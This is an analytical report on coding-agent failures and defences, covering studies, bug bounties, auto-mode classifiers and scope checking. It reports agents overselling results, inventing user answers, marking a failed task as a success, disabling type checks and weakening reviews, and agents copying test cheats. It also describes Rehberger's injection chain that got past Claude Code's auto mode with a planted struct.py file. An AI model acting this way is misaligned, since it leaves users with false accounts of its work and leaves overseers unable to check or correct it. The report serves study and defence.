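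Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post by Ryan Greenblatt, describes agents doing sloppy work and overselling it. Greenblatt often gives agents difficult tasks whose results are hard to check, and acknowledges that this probably makes the problem more common and more visible. Companies that delegate long projects may be using agents in a similar way.

### The study of 8,600 sessions

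Greenblatt's post inspired *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which the AI research organisation Transluce published in August 2026. Transluce examined about 8,600 real coding-agent sessions, some from SWE-chat and the rest from its own staff. It looked for overselling, where the agent gives the user a more favourable impression than the evidence in the session supports, and for monitor evasion, where the agent weakens a review or check of its work without permission.

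Claude Opus 5 judged each session against a detailed rubric. Another Claude model had drafted the rubrics, and Transluce's staff revised them after spot-checking results from 100 random sessions. A case counted as severe if the behaviour was flagrant or its consequences were serious, for example if unreviewed code went into production. For every case marked severe, GPT-5.6 Sol then wrote the best argument that the behaviour was absent and decided whether to overturn the verdict.

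| | SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Any overselling | 34.7% of 4,788 | 5.7% of 3,627 |
| Severe overselling | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Any weakening of review | 14.7% of 4,990 | 0.7% of 3,671 |
| Severe weakening of review | 1.9% | 0.0% |

The headline rates of 1.8% and 1.9% apply only to the public sessions. Pooling both sources would give about 1.1% for each behaviour, but the sources differ so much that an average isn't very informative. The totals for overselling of any severity are less certain than the severe rates, because the verifier checked only severe cases. The judge also counted misleading claims even if the agent corrected them later, so many of these claims may have had no chance to compound.

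One severe case shows how an error can compound. During a planning process, an agent was supposed to ask the user questions and save the answers in a file. Later agents would treat those answers as settled. The question tool was broken and returned 16 empty replies. The agent invented an answer each time, saved the file and presented a summary of the answers as the user's decisions. The user noticed and the agent's changes were undone, so the case counted as severe because it was flagrant, not because it did lasting harm. If the user hadn't noticed, other agents would have built a product based on the invented answers.

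In another case, an agent coordinating several others saw one of them fail, did the work itself and then recorded the failed agent's task as a success. Transluce found that agents often justified skipping a check as pragmatic, particularly when they thought the change was small.

Transluce publishes a breakdown by model but warns against using it to compare models. The share of sessions with overselling ranged from 17% for Opus 4.7 to 62% for Haiku 4.5, but those figures come from only 46 and 37 sessions, respectively. Opus 4.6 accounted for 3,741 of the 4,788 sessions. More sessions wouldn't make the comparison fair, because people chose which model to use for each job. A model that mostly gets quick jobs without tests has more opportunity to claim success without evidence, and an agent can evade a review only in a project that requires one.

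Almost half of the severe cases of weakened review, 41 in total, came from one user whose projects had explicit review rules. Without those cases, the rate would fall from 1.9% to about 1.1%. A fair comparison would give each model the same tasks under the same rules.

### How cheating spread between agents

Errors can also pass from one agent to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments in which agents solved programming problems that each contained one faulty test. No correct program could pass the test, and the instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy it. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the fault. In most of the team experiments, agents could read a shared file of their teammates' code, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" if it hadn't.

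When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Each cheat broke an explicit rule and so exceeded the agent's scope, but the process began with someone else's mistake in the test. The automatic check approved code that matched the mistake, and other agents apparently took the approval as permission.

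Rejecting the cheats only partly solved the problem. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved just one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. Seeing the cheat may have taught them how to cheat as well as suggesting that cheating was allowed.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. How far cheating spread depended on the problem. On one problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but on another, none of the 3,055 submissions was a cheat. If the 44% and 2% combine both problems, part of the gap may come from differences between the problems rather than from the neighbours' influence.

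Warnings worked less well once the system had accepted a cheat. After an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. Starting again with a new agent helped more. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they continued in the same conversation. A new agent that received only the previous agent's notes cheated 39% of the time, close to the 32% for agents whose first problem had offered no example of cheating.

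Most of these results come from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Cheating therefore does not necessarily spread through teams of agents, but a company that tests its agents one at a time could miss the problem.

### Silent corruption

Errors are hardest to count when they leave wrong data or broken code in place without any visible failure. If an agent updates 10,000 customer records and gets 0.1% of them wrong, ten customers will have the wrong address or balance. A colleague who checks 100 records at random has about a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. Later reports and decisions may then rely on the bad records, and over time the backups will contain them too.

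Code can decay in a similar way. In one of Transluce's sessions, an agent faced errors from a type checker, which catches certain mistakes before a program runs. The agent wrote a loop that switched the checker off for the test files in two directories. This hid the existing errors and would also hide any later type errors in those files.

Every public source misses much of this. An incident enters a database only if someone notices the damage and connects it to an agent, perhaps months later. Tang and colleagues counted only problems that a developer objected to. Transluce's judge could flag problems without an objection, but it had only the transcript, so it often couldn't determine how much a skipped test mattered, and it had trouble detecting what the agent had left out. Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that their collection almost certainly undercounts failures that leave no trace.

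Auditors could get a better count by checking a random sample of completed tasks instead of relying on complaints. They would compare the results with the original records some weeks later and report how many tasks contained an error that nobody had noticed. This would give an error rate per completed task, but it would be slow and expensive, and none of these studies did it.

### Common errors and cheap errors

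Compounding errors may well be the most common of the five failures. More than a third of the SWE-chat sessions contained a claim that the evidence didn't support, and any such claim could cause errors in later steps. But that figure doesn't show how often an error grew into harm. Only two of the 199 incidents that Wang, Alam and colleagues labelled by cause had the label closest to compounding.

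There is also some evidence that these errors are under-reported. The false reports that Tang and colleagues found occurred in at most 18% of their sessions, the share if no session had more than one. Transluce's judge, which didn't rely on complaints, flagged overselling in almost twice that share of SWE-chat sessions. The samples only partly overlap and the definitions differ, so the gap is only weak evidence that developers don't object to many false claims. It doesn't show that compounding errors are reported less often than leaks, which can also go unnoticed.

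The main objection is that most of these errors do little harm. Tang and colleagues found that developers lost only effort or trust in 90.5% of episodes, and that another 8.4% did damage that was easy to reverse. Just 11 episodes (0.07%), or about one per 1,900 sessions, did damage that was hard to reverse. That is a high rate for serious harm, but most of the 11 involved agents crossing explicit limits, so they are better evidence of agents exceeding their scope than of compounding errors.

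This evidence that the damage is small has a serious weakness. The language model that rated severity agreed with human experts only 64% of the time. More importantly, the sample included only episodes that a developer had caught, and the developers' corrections may have kept the damage small. An agent working overnight without supervision could keep building on the same mistake for much longer. Errors that nobody caught might be even more trivial than those in the sample, or more damaging.

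Small costs can also add up. Overselling at the SWE-chat rate would affect 347,000 of the invented company's million monthly sessions. If each cost a dollar, about a minute of an engineer's time, the total would roughly equal the $350,000 the company loses to accidents and injections combined. At the rate in Transluce's own sessions, each would have to cost about $6 to reach the same total. Compounding errors could therefore rank first by expected loss even without a disaster, but only if the company counts wasted working time as damage.

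## What bug bounties and security advisories reward

Bug bounties are companies' standing offers to pay outsiders for reports of security flaws, and they usually don't cover other kinds of failure. A researcher who can hijack an agent by email may earn thousands of dollars, but a user whose agent has been corrupting customer records unnoticed usually can't claim anything. Much of the public evidence about agents starts as bounty reports, so the payment rules affect which failures look common.

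### From a report to a payment

In GitHub's bounty programme, for example, a researcher first checks that the flaw is of a kind GitHub pays for, then has to demonstrate it. In *Raising the bar*, Brown (2026) asks for a working proof of concept (a demonstration that carries out the attack) and considers a report incomplete if it only describes what a flaw could lead to. GitHub bases the price on its rating of the flaw's severity. GitHub (2026) published fixed prices for reports made from 27 July.

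| Severity | Public programme | Invited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

One critical finding earns an invitation, as do two high, four medium or seven low ones.

This process favours failures that an outsider can trigger on demand. Suppose an agent deletes its user's database while trying to fix a login error. The user gave the agent its credentials, so nobody gained access they lacked before. The deletion may also be hard to repeat. In the accidents that Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt, no model repeated the harm in more than a third of sessions. OpenAI (2026) pays for a report of a hijacked agent only if the attack works at least half the time. It doesn't apply that threshold to accidents, but most of these accidents would probably fail it.

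The threshold also excludes some real attacks. An injection that works one time in ten falls far below it, but an attacker can send more emails. OpenAI still has a good reason to set a threshold, because its staff would otherwise spend time on flukes.

Researchers also have to stop before they cause harm. Anthropic tells them to avoid destroying data and forbids attacks on other people's accounts. These limits help explain why the disclosures in the Agent Incident Registry include almost no actual harm.

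### What five programmes pay for

The table compares OpenAI's safety bounty, which opened in March 2026, with four other programmes. Anthropic's rules are those of 7 May 2026. GitHub's rules cover its coding assistant, Copilot, and Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* covers the consumer version of a different assistant, also called Copilot. The details of Google's programme, which began in October 2025, come from SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. OpenAI's maximum reward comes from Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

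| Programme | What a report must show | Highest listed payment | What earns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A repeatable hijack or leak, or another agent action that could plausibly do material harm | $7,500 | Jailbreaks |
| Anthropic | A working attack on its code or infrastructure | None in the policy, apart from some flat $100 awards | Jailbreaks, hallucinations and other model responses |
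| Google | An attack that, for example, changes a victim's account or leaks sensitive data | $20,000 | Prompt injection, jailbreaks and misalignment in themselves |
| Microsoft | A direct effect on customers' security | $30,000 | Injection that affects only the attacker |
| GitHub | A concrete breach, such as access outside the assigned repository or a skipped approval | $10,000, or more for invited researchers | Influence over Copilot's output alone |

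None of the five pays for prompt injection just because a model obeyed the attacker's text. Google's position can look contradictory, since it excludes prompt injection but, according to Briefly's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, would reward an injected instruction that makes Google Home unlock a door. The likely explanation is that Google pays for the effect, whatever the technique. (The $30,000 in that headline presumably includes bonuses on top of the $20,000.)

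Data exfiltration qualifies most easily when an attacker causes it, because access to somebody else's data clearly proves a breach. But Anthropic excludes dependency hijacking, in which an attacker takes over a software package that a product relies on, so a report about an attack like the one on LiteLLM might earn no bounty. When an agent misjudges what it may share, an outsider has no attack to demonstrate.

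GitHub's bug bounty rules for its Model Context Protocol server would apparently exclude even a serious leak. The server uses the user's credentials, and GitHub pays only if the server returns data or performs an action that those credentials should not allow. In the attack on this server that Willison described, the agent revealed data from private repositories to a stranger, but the user was entitled to read those repositories, so the server would have respected the user's permissions.

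A report that an agent exceeded its scope can qualify if the agent bypassed a barrier. GitHub will consider a report that its coding agent reached a secret outside the assigned repository, or changed a protected branch without the required review. OpenAI's category for other harmful actions is broader and could cover an agent deleting more than it was asked to, if the report shows plausible and material harm.

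Misuse within granted permissions rarely qualifies for a bounty. GitHub excludes harm from changes that the user reviewed and accepted. Microsoft generally excludes flaws that depend on a user's configuration or actions. Its rules for a Microsoft 365 Copilot event in early 2026 also excluded insecurely designed agents that users had built. Compounding errors are even less likely to qualify. GitHub doesn't pay for incorrect code, and Anthropic doesn't pay for hallucinations.

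Most of these exclusions are sensible, because a bounty pays for information that a company can use to fix something, and the companies already know that models make mistakes. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* similarly separates security vulnerabilities, which need a fix, from abuse risks, which are often inherent to a feature. But failures that are inherent to a product can still cause most of the damage.

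### What the payments measure

Bounty payments depend on more than how dangerous a flaw is. Microsoft pays $30,000, $20,000 or $10,000 for the same critical code injection, depending on the quality of the report. It pays at most $8,000 for "inference manipulation", presumably the listed type closest to prompt injection, and $12,000 for information disclosure. An injection that leaked data could fall under either type, in which case Microsoft would pay the higher award.

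Some payments for serious attacks are very small. Researcher Aonan Guan showed that prompt injection could make agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub leak access keys and other secrets. Anthropic paid $100, GitHub $500 and Google an undisclosed sum, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. Anthropic's policy is to pay $100 for reports that lead to a documentation change, which may be how it classified this one.

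Total payouts are much larger, but they mostly reward ordinary software flaws. Google paid $17.1 million to 747 researchers in 2025, up from $11.8 million to 660 in 2024, according to heise online's *Google*. The average per researcher rose from about $17,900 to $22,900. Microsoft (2025) reported a similar yearly total, $17 million.

By October 2025, Google had paid a total of just over $430,000 for flaws in AI products. Even if it had paid all of that in 2025, AI would account for only about 2.5% of the year's rewards. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes an invitation-only AI hacking event in Tokyo in April 2025, which produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards. If the $430,000 includes those rewards, roughly nine-tenths of it came from that event, and the total mainly reflects when Google invited people to look for flaws.

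Google's event on cloud products that June paid $1.6 million for 130 reports, or about $12,300 per report, compared with roughly $5,700 in Tokyo. The averages alone don't show whether the AI flaws were less severe or Google set lower rewards for them.

Companies can also steer researchers towards a particular kind of failure. For a live hacking event, Microsoft offered a bonus multiplier on awards for prompt injection. Such an offer would probably increase reports of prompt injection even if the products had become no easier to attack.

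Researchers' use of AI has made report counts even harder to interpret. Brown describes a sharp rise in submissions that show no real security impact, and writes that some programmes have shut down. According to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million*, the Internet Bug Bounty temporarily stopped taking reports, but Google still expects its own payouts to rise in 2026. GitHub now limits researchers without a track record to four initial submissions. A fall in reports to GitHub after July could therefore reflect the new limit rather than safer products.

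HackerOne hosts the GitHub and Anthropic programmes, and Bugcrowd hosts OpenAI's. Both companies sell hosting, so they benefit commercially when reports and payouts grow, and any totals they publish also serve as advertising.

### Why many advisories can be a good sign

A security advisory is a public notice that a product has a flaw, usually with instructions for fixing it. Many advisories carry a CVE number, a standard identifier that lets different companies refer to the same flaw. According to Help Net Security, OWASP's 2026 report on agent security lists the agent projects with the most advisories.

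| Project | Security advisories |
|---|---|
| n8n, a workflow platform | 57 |
| Claude Code | 22 |
| AutoGPT | 15 |
| Dify | 13 |
| Roo-Code | 11 |

An advisory appears only after someone looks for a flaw, finds it and reports it, and the developer confirms it and decides to publish. A project with generous bounties and open records will accumulate more advisories than one that discourages researchers or fixes flaws quietly, so n8n's advisory count doesn't establish that it is the most dangerous of the five.

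Suppose one project has 40 flaws and another has 200. Researchers study the first more closely and find half of its flaws but only a tenth of the second's, so each project receives 20 valid reports. The first publishes 18 advisories and the second publishes four. The second looks much safer by advisory count, but it still has 180 undiscovered flaws, compared with 20 in the first.

The counts also aren't adjusted for how many people use each project, how old it is or how much it can do. A workflow platform that connects to many outside services has many places for ordinary software flaws, some of which may have nothing to do with a model's decisions. Frequent releases create more chances for mistakes, and seven of the 53 projects in OWASP's survey release updates at least daily.

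Claude Code's 22 advisories are probably an undercount of its known flaws. *Even Claude agrees* (Lyons, 2026) reports that Anthropic fixed a hole in Claude Code's network sandbox without a CVE or public disclosure. One of the flaws Guan found in the sandbox could have let an attacker send credentials or source code to any server. Guan said it was the second time in five months that Anthropic had silently fixed a sandbox bypass. The Next Web also found no advisories or CVEs for the three hijacks that Anthropic, Google and GitHub had paid for. Users who kept an older version got no notice that they were at risk.

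A large number of advisories can still be a warning. If researchers keep finding the same kind of flaw after several fixes, the design is probably at fault. A buyer would learn more from reading them and checking how quickly the developer fixed each flaw than from comparing totals.

### Is auto mode a security boundary?

A company's definition of a security boundary can affect whether a report earns a payment or leads to an advisory. In August 2026, Johann Rehberger reported the attack that made Claude Code run hostile code in auto mode in most trials, though the number of trials was small. Anthropic closed the report as "Informative", a status for reports that a company doesn't treat as vulnerabilities to fix.

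In the attack Crosley describes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the attacker's website returned an error to the agent's first request, so the agent used another tool to download an archive. The archive contained encoded data and a program to decode it. The agent refused to run the unknown program and wrote its own decoder in Python. But it ran the decoder in the folder with the extracted files, where the attacker had placed a file called struct.py. Python searches that folder before its standard library, so the decoder loaded the attacker's file instead of the standard module with the same name.

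Every command looked like a reasonable part of the task. According to Rehberger, whose account Crosley relays, Anthropic replied that it doesn't expect a classifier to catch a determined attack built from harmless-looking steps. In this view, the real boundary is operating-system isolation and limits on network access.

Rehberger is the source for Anthropic's reply, but Anthropic's own pages support part of his account. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* warns that auto mode "reduces permission prompts but does not guarantee safety". When it introduced the feature, Anthropic also wrote that auto mode was not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, so the company didn't invent the limitation to avoid paying Rehberger.

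There is a good case for Anthropic's classification. A security boundary is a rule that software should enforce every time, so one violation reveals a bug that someone can fix. A classifier makes judgements, and some will be wrong. Anthropic reports that auto mode missed 7% of a set of synthetic attacks even after improvements. If every miss were a vulnerability, a researcher who generated 1,000 similar attacks could file about 70 reports, many of which would have no separate fix. Crosley adds that developers would rely on a stronger guarantee, which no classifier could meet.

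Anthropic's bounty policy appears to make the same distinction. Anthropic welcomes reports of ways to run a command without triggering Claude Code's approval prompt, because the prompt should always appear. If it appears and the user approves a harmful command, the software has worked as designed. Rehberger's attack resembles the second case, except that the classifier gives the approval instead of the user.

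Rehberger objects that Anthropic is sending mixed messages. The company promoted a commissioned test in which no prompt injection succeeded in auto mode, then treated a working attack as outside what the feature promises. Anthropic also says the classifier is designed never to approve data exfiltration, which many readers would take to describe a boundary.

A stronger objection comes from Anthropic's documentation, which lists the isolation needed for hands-off work in auto mode as "None; a sandbox or container adds defense in depth". If isolation is the real boundary, users who follow this advice have no boundary. Anthropic's *How we approach security* recommends virtual machines, especially for work with external web services, but a user could easily set up auto mode without reading that page.

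Making auto mode the default also weakens Anthropic's case, because many users now start in it without choosing it. In its bounty policy, Anthropic holds users responsible for some risks of a different setting, which accepts file edits automatically, because they chose to enable that setting.

In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) agrees with Rehberger that a sandbox is the only safe way to run an agent that attackers might target. He also highlights runs where Claude detected the malware and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. A classifier can therefore miss an attack and also make recovery harder.

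Anthropic's classification is reasonable as a bounty rule, but its advice that auto mode needs no isolation is much harder to defend. Within a week of Rehberger's post, Anthropic released an update that stopped auto mode from automatically approving some attempts to bypass network limits. Crosley points out that Anthropic doesn't claim in the release notes that the change would have stopped this attack.

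### What a ranking from bounties would look like

Bounty data can help rank how easy products are to attack if researchers put similar effort into each one under the same rules. Ideally, the same researchers would have the same time, prizes and definition of success for every agent, and the comparison would count the distinct flaws they found. Public programmes rarely meet those conditions, but their price lists help show what companies want to prevent. Google offers $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in its main products, and $15,000 for one that steals sensitive data.

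Bounty and advisory data can't show which failures cause the most harm in use, because the rules exclude most accidents. Most of the harmful incidents that Wang, Alam and colleagues counted had no attacker, so probably few would have earned a bounty. A ranking based on payouts would put prompt injection far ahead of accidental deletion even if no criminal had ever used prompt injection successfully.

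These records don't fully show even how attackable an agent is. Anthropic didn't classify Rehberger's attack as a vulnerability, so the attack presumably added nothing to Claude Code's advisory count.

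## How the chosen threat model decides which defences get built

A developer has to decide what a safeguard should catch before building or testing it. Anthropic published that decision for the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. It considered four causes of dangerous actions: overeagerness, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a model with goals of its own. Blocking the action prevents the harm in all four cases, but Anthropic tuned the classifier for overeagerness and honest mistakes because internal testing had produced specific examples of them.

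An internal log is good evidence of what a company's own agents do, but it contains only behaviour that someone noticed, so it will include few silent errors. It will also include few prompt injections if few criminals have targeted the company's engineers. A bank whose agent reads payment descriptions written by strangers could reasonably base its threat model on a different failure, such as prompt injection.

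### How auto mode checks an action

Auto mode checks both what the agent reads and what it does. A probe scans incoming material, such as web pages and command output, and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to redirect the agent. A classifier then checks the agent's proposed actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. It skips file reads and searches, which change nothing, and edits inside the project, which the user can review through version control.

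The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same information and writes out its reasoning. After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue its way to an approval, and removes tool output so that injected text can't reach the classifier. This protection against attackers makes some accidents harder to catch. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a list or made it up.

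Anthropic accepted the drawback of withholding the agent's messages and tool output from the classifier partly because, in a test, the classifier did worse on overeager actions when it had them. This may be because a longer transcript is harder to read and contains more of the agent's own framing.

### Three test sets

Anthropic measured the classifier on three sets of actions. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that it let through.

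| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic staff's sessions | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage prevents about 810 needless refusals in every 10,000 ordinary actions, but it lets through about five more of the 52 overeager actions. Developers accept this because dangerous actions are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one action in 10,000 is dangerous. In a million actions, the full classifier would stop about 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and block 4,000 harmless ones. The first stage alone would stop about 93 dangerous ones but block 85,000 harmless ones, and many users would probably switch it off.

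The test sets follow from the threat model. The 52 overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. A company that mainly feared injection would have collected poisoned web pages and emails, while one that feared compounding errors would have needed long sessions with a known mistake near the start. Anthropic's three sets contain neither, and no harmful actions that the user had clearly ordered, so the results can't show how auto mode handles these cases. The Trajectory Labs evaluation later covered injection, although it mostly measured the underlying models.

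Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number", but with only 52 cases, the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also used these 52 cases to tune the first stage, so the classifier might do worse on new ones.

Anthropic tuned the classifier to catch overeager actions, but it missed them three times as often as it missed exfiltration. This is probably because sending passwords to an unknown address looks wrong whatever the user said, whereas overwriting a project's history may be fine if the user agreed to it. A threat model directs a developer's effort, but some failures are still harder to recognise than others.

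Anthropic has since treated exfiltration and deletion differently. It now puts exfiltration among its "hard denies", which the classifier is designed never to approve, even at the user's request. A user who wants to send the data has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The same rule would be impractical for deletion, because deleting files is part of ordinary programming.

Testing with attackers in mind also changed what information the classifier receives. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. In response, Anthropic gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the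 miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

### When the user doesn't state the limits

An outside test found much higher miss rates for the failure that auto mode was tuned to catch. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and clearing out old files. The tasks deliberately leave some limits unstated. For example, the user asks the agent to remove old files from certain experiments but doesn't say that it may delete only the user's own files.

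| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Yang and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that any of the three checkers could tell the two kinds of action apart. Claude Code had far higher rates of misses and needless refusals than in Anthropic's own tests. The choice of tasks is a more likely explanation than the newer model the classifier ran on in this test. Anthropic's 10,000 ordinary actions covered everyday work, while nearly every action here deleted, cancelled or restarted something on vague instructions.

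The labels are open to dispute because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor any tool output. A human approver who didn't know the rule would probably have missed many of them too. But Anthropic's classifier is supposed to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised, so it should have blocked these actions until the user confirmed them.

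Using a stronger model did not fix the problem. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more after the switch. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to answer at the second stage, which the product counts as a block. False blocks on a separate set of 224 legitimate actions rose from 23 to 134.

Adding a sentence to each request that stated the limits worked far better. When Yang and colleagues specified the permitted environment, owner and project, the checkers' miss rates on the same actions fell to between 8% and 26%, and the checkers blocked only 2% or 3% of authorised actions. When the agents repeated all 128 tasks with the added sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

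A team worried mainly about attackers might never consider this remedy, because it involves no detection. It may also work less well outside the experiment. Yang and colleagues derived the sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so the rules were complete and correct. Real users may forget a rule or not realise that the agent needs it.

The experiment also gives a better idea of how many violations the classifier may miss when tool output is hidden from it. In a common procedure that could run with any model, checkers with stated limits but no tool output missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations. With tool output, they missed 4%, because they could see whose job each number referred to. Showing the output would also let an attacker's text reach the checker, so a developer has to decide which failure matters more. Yang and colleagues did not test injected text in the checkers' inputs.

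Codex's checker can also approve actions outside the user's limits, because it rates how risky an action is as well as how well the user authorised it. In one run with stated limits, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them. Its written reasons for 15 of the 16 mentioned that the action was small, contained or reversible. These approvals are defensible if the aim is to prevent serious damage, but not if the aim is to keep the agent within its instructions.

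### How well people do the same job

Anthropic's case for auto mode relies heavily on evidence that people review permission requests poorly. Users approve 97% of them, compared with 61% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, recruited through a research company. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect.

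| | Dangerous commands caught |
|---|---|
| Human testers | 143 of 1,053 (13.6%) |
| Auto mode, given the same commands | 937 of 1,053 (89%) |

The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length. The testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught from 89% to just under 90%.

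Anthropic ran this study on its own product and published it when announcing that auto mode would become the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own code, so they may have approved commands they would otherwise have questioned. But they knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful. The study is good evidence that people overlook a dangerous request in a long series of routine ones, but weaker evidence about how an engineer would handle one request a week to change a live database.

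Supervising an agent is difficult partly because, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out, the same person has to pursue a goal with the agent, judge its accuracy and foresee the side effects of each step. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models the effect of fatigue and finds that asking people to approve more actions can make an agent less safe, because each extra request makes them more likely to approve the next one without thinking. This result is calculated rather than observed in people, but the decline among Anthropic's testers is consistent with it.

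### What each threat model pays for

A company that worries most about injection will usually build filters for incoming text, such as auto mode's probe. It may also separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such design, CaMeL, which keeps untrusted data from controlling the agent's actions and restricts the agent's use of tools. A stranger's email could then supply a meeting date but could not give the agent a new task.

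Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits the agent's design instead of trying to recognise attacks. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent that works without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- It can process untrustworthy input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

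An email assistant could comply by reading mail only from trusted senders, by working in a test environment without private data, or by sending messages only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. An agent that needs all three properties at once needs human approval or another reliable check. Anthropic's testers caught few dangerous commands, so human approval may be a weak substitute.

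The rule permits some arrangements that would be dangerous for other reasons. One of Meta's examples is a coding agent that can change production systems with little human involvement. The agent complies because the company filters out material from untrusted authors. Such an agent could still delete a live database by mistake, as Replit's did. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't sufficiently protect against agent mistakes or excessive privileges.

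A company worried about exfiltration will spend more on restricting credentials and outgoing traffic. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends short-lived credentials that work only for a particular task and service. It also explains why having a person approve outgoing messages isn't enough. If a support agent reads customers' records and drafts a reply, a person can stop the reply, but the agent has already read the records and might disclose them through another permitted route.

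For accidents, the most useful defences are often those that reverse the damage. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. The model took a wrong action in 130 of them and followed an injected instruction in 21. Most of the reports came from GitHub issues, so accidents were bound to make up a large share. In 40% of the harmful or demonstrated cases with a known outcome, nobody could fully recover the data.

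Zhong and colleagues therefore built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a temporary layer until the user accepts them. It also takes a snapshot after each command, so the agent can see what changed and go back. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions for the user.

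A snapshot protects files on the user's machine but not data held elsewhere. It would not have reversed the PocketOS deletion, because the agent sent that command to the hosting company. It also cannot take back a payment or an email.

Undo is also useful when the user ordered the harmful command. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asked an agent to run a deployment tool that, unknown to the user, also overwrote the program's source code. Another user requested a database update that also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed both commands because the users had requested them. An approver blocked both after receiving a short report of what each command did in a sandbox trial run, and the agent then found a safe way to finish. The approver took about three seconds, roughly as long as without the report. These two cases show that the method can work, but not how often such commands occur.

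Compounding errors need checks between steps, and the checker has to look at the work itself. Claude Code can keep an agent working until it meets a stated goal. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a separate model decides whether the agent has finished, but that model can't run commands or read files, so it relies on what appears in the conversation. This works well for a goal such as passing a set of tests, because the test results appear there. With a vague goal such as "finish the project", an agent that oversells its work could pass the check just by claiming success.

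Checkpoints would limit how much work depends on an early mistake. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of how developers supervise coding agents, suggests providing checkpoints and rollback for an agent's other actions as well as for code. It leaves open whether this would reduce the effort of supervising agents.

| Defence | Main target | Also helps against | What it leaves uncovered |
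|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on incoming text | Prompt injection | Exfiltration caused by injection | Any failure without planted text |
| Separating instructions from data | Prompt injection | Exfiltration caused by injection | Mistakes in the agent's own plan; harmful orders from the user |
| Rule of Two | Prompt injection | Exfiltration caused by injection | Accidents and misuse by an agent with production access |
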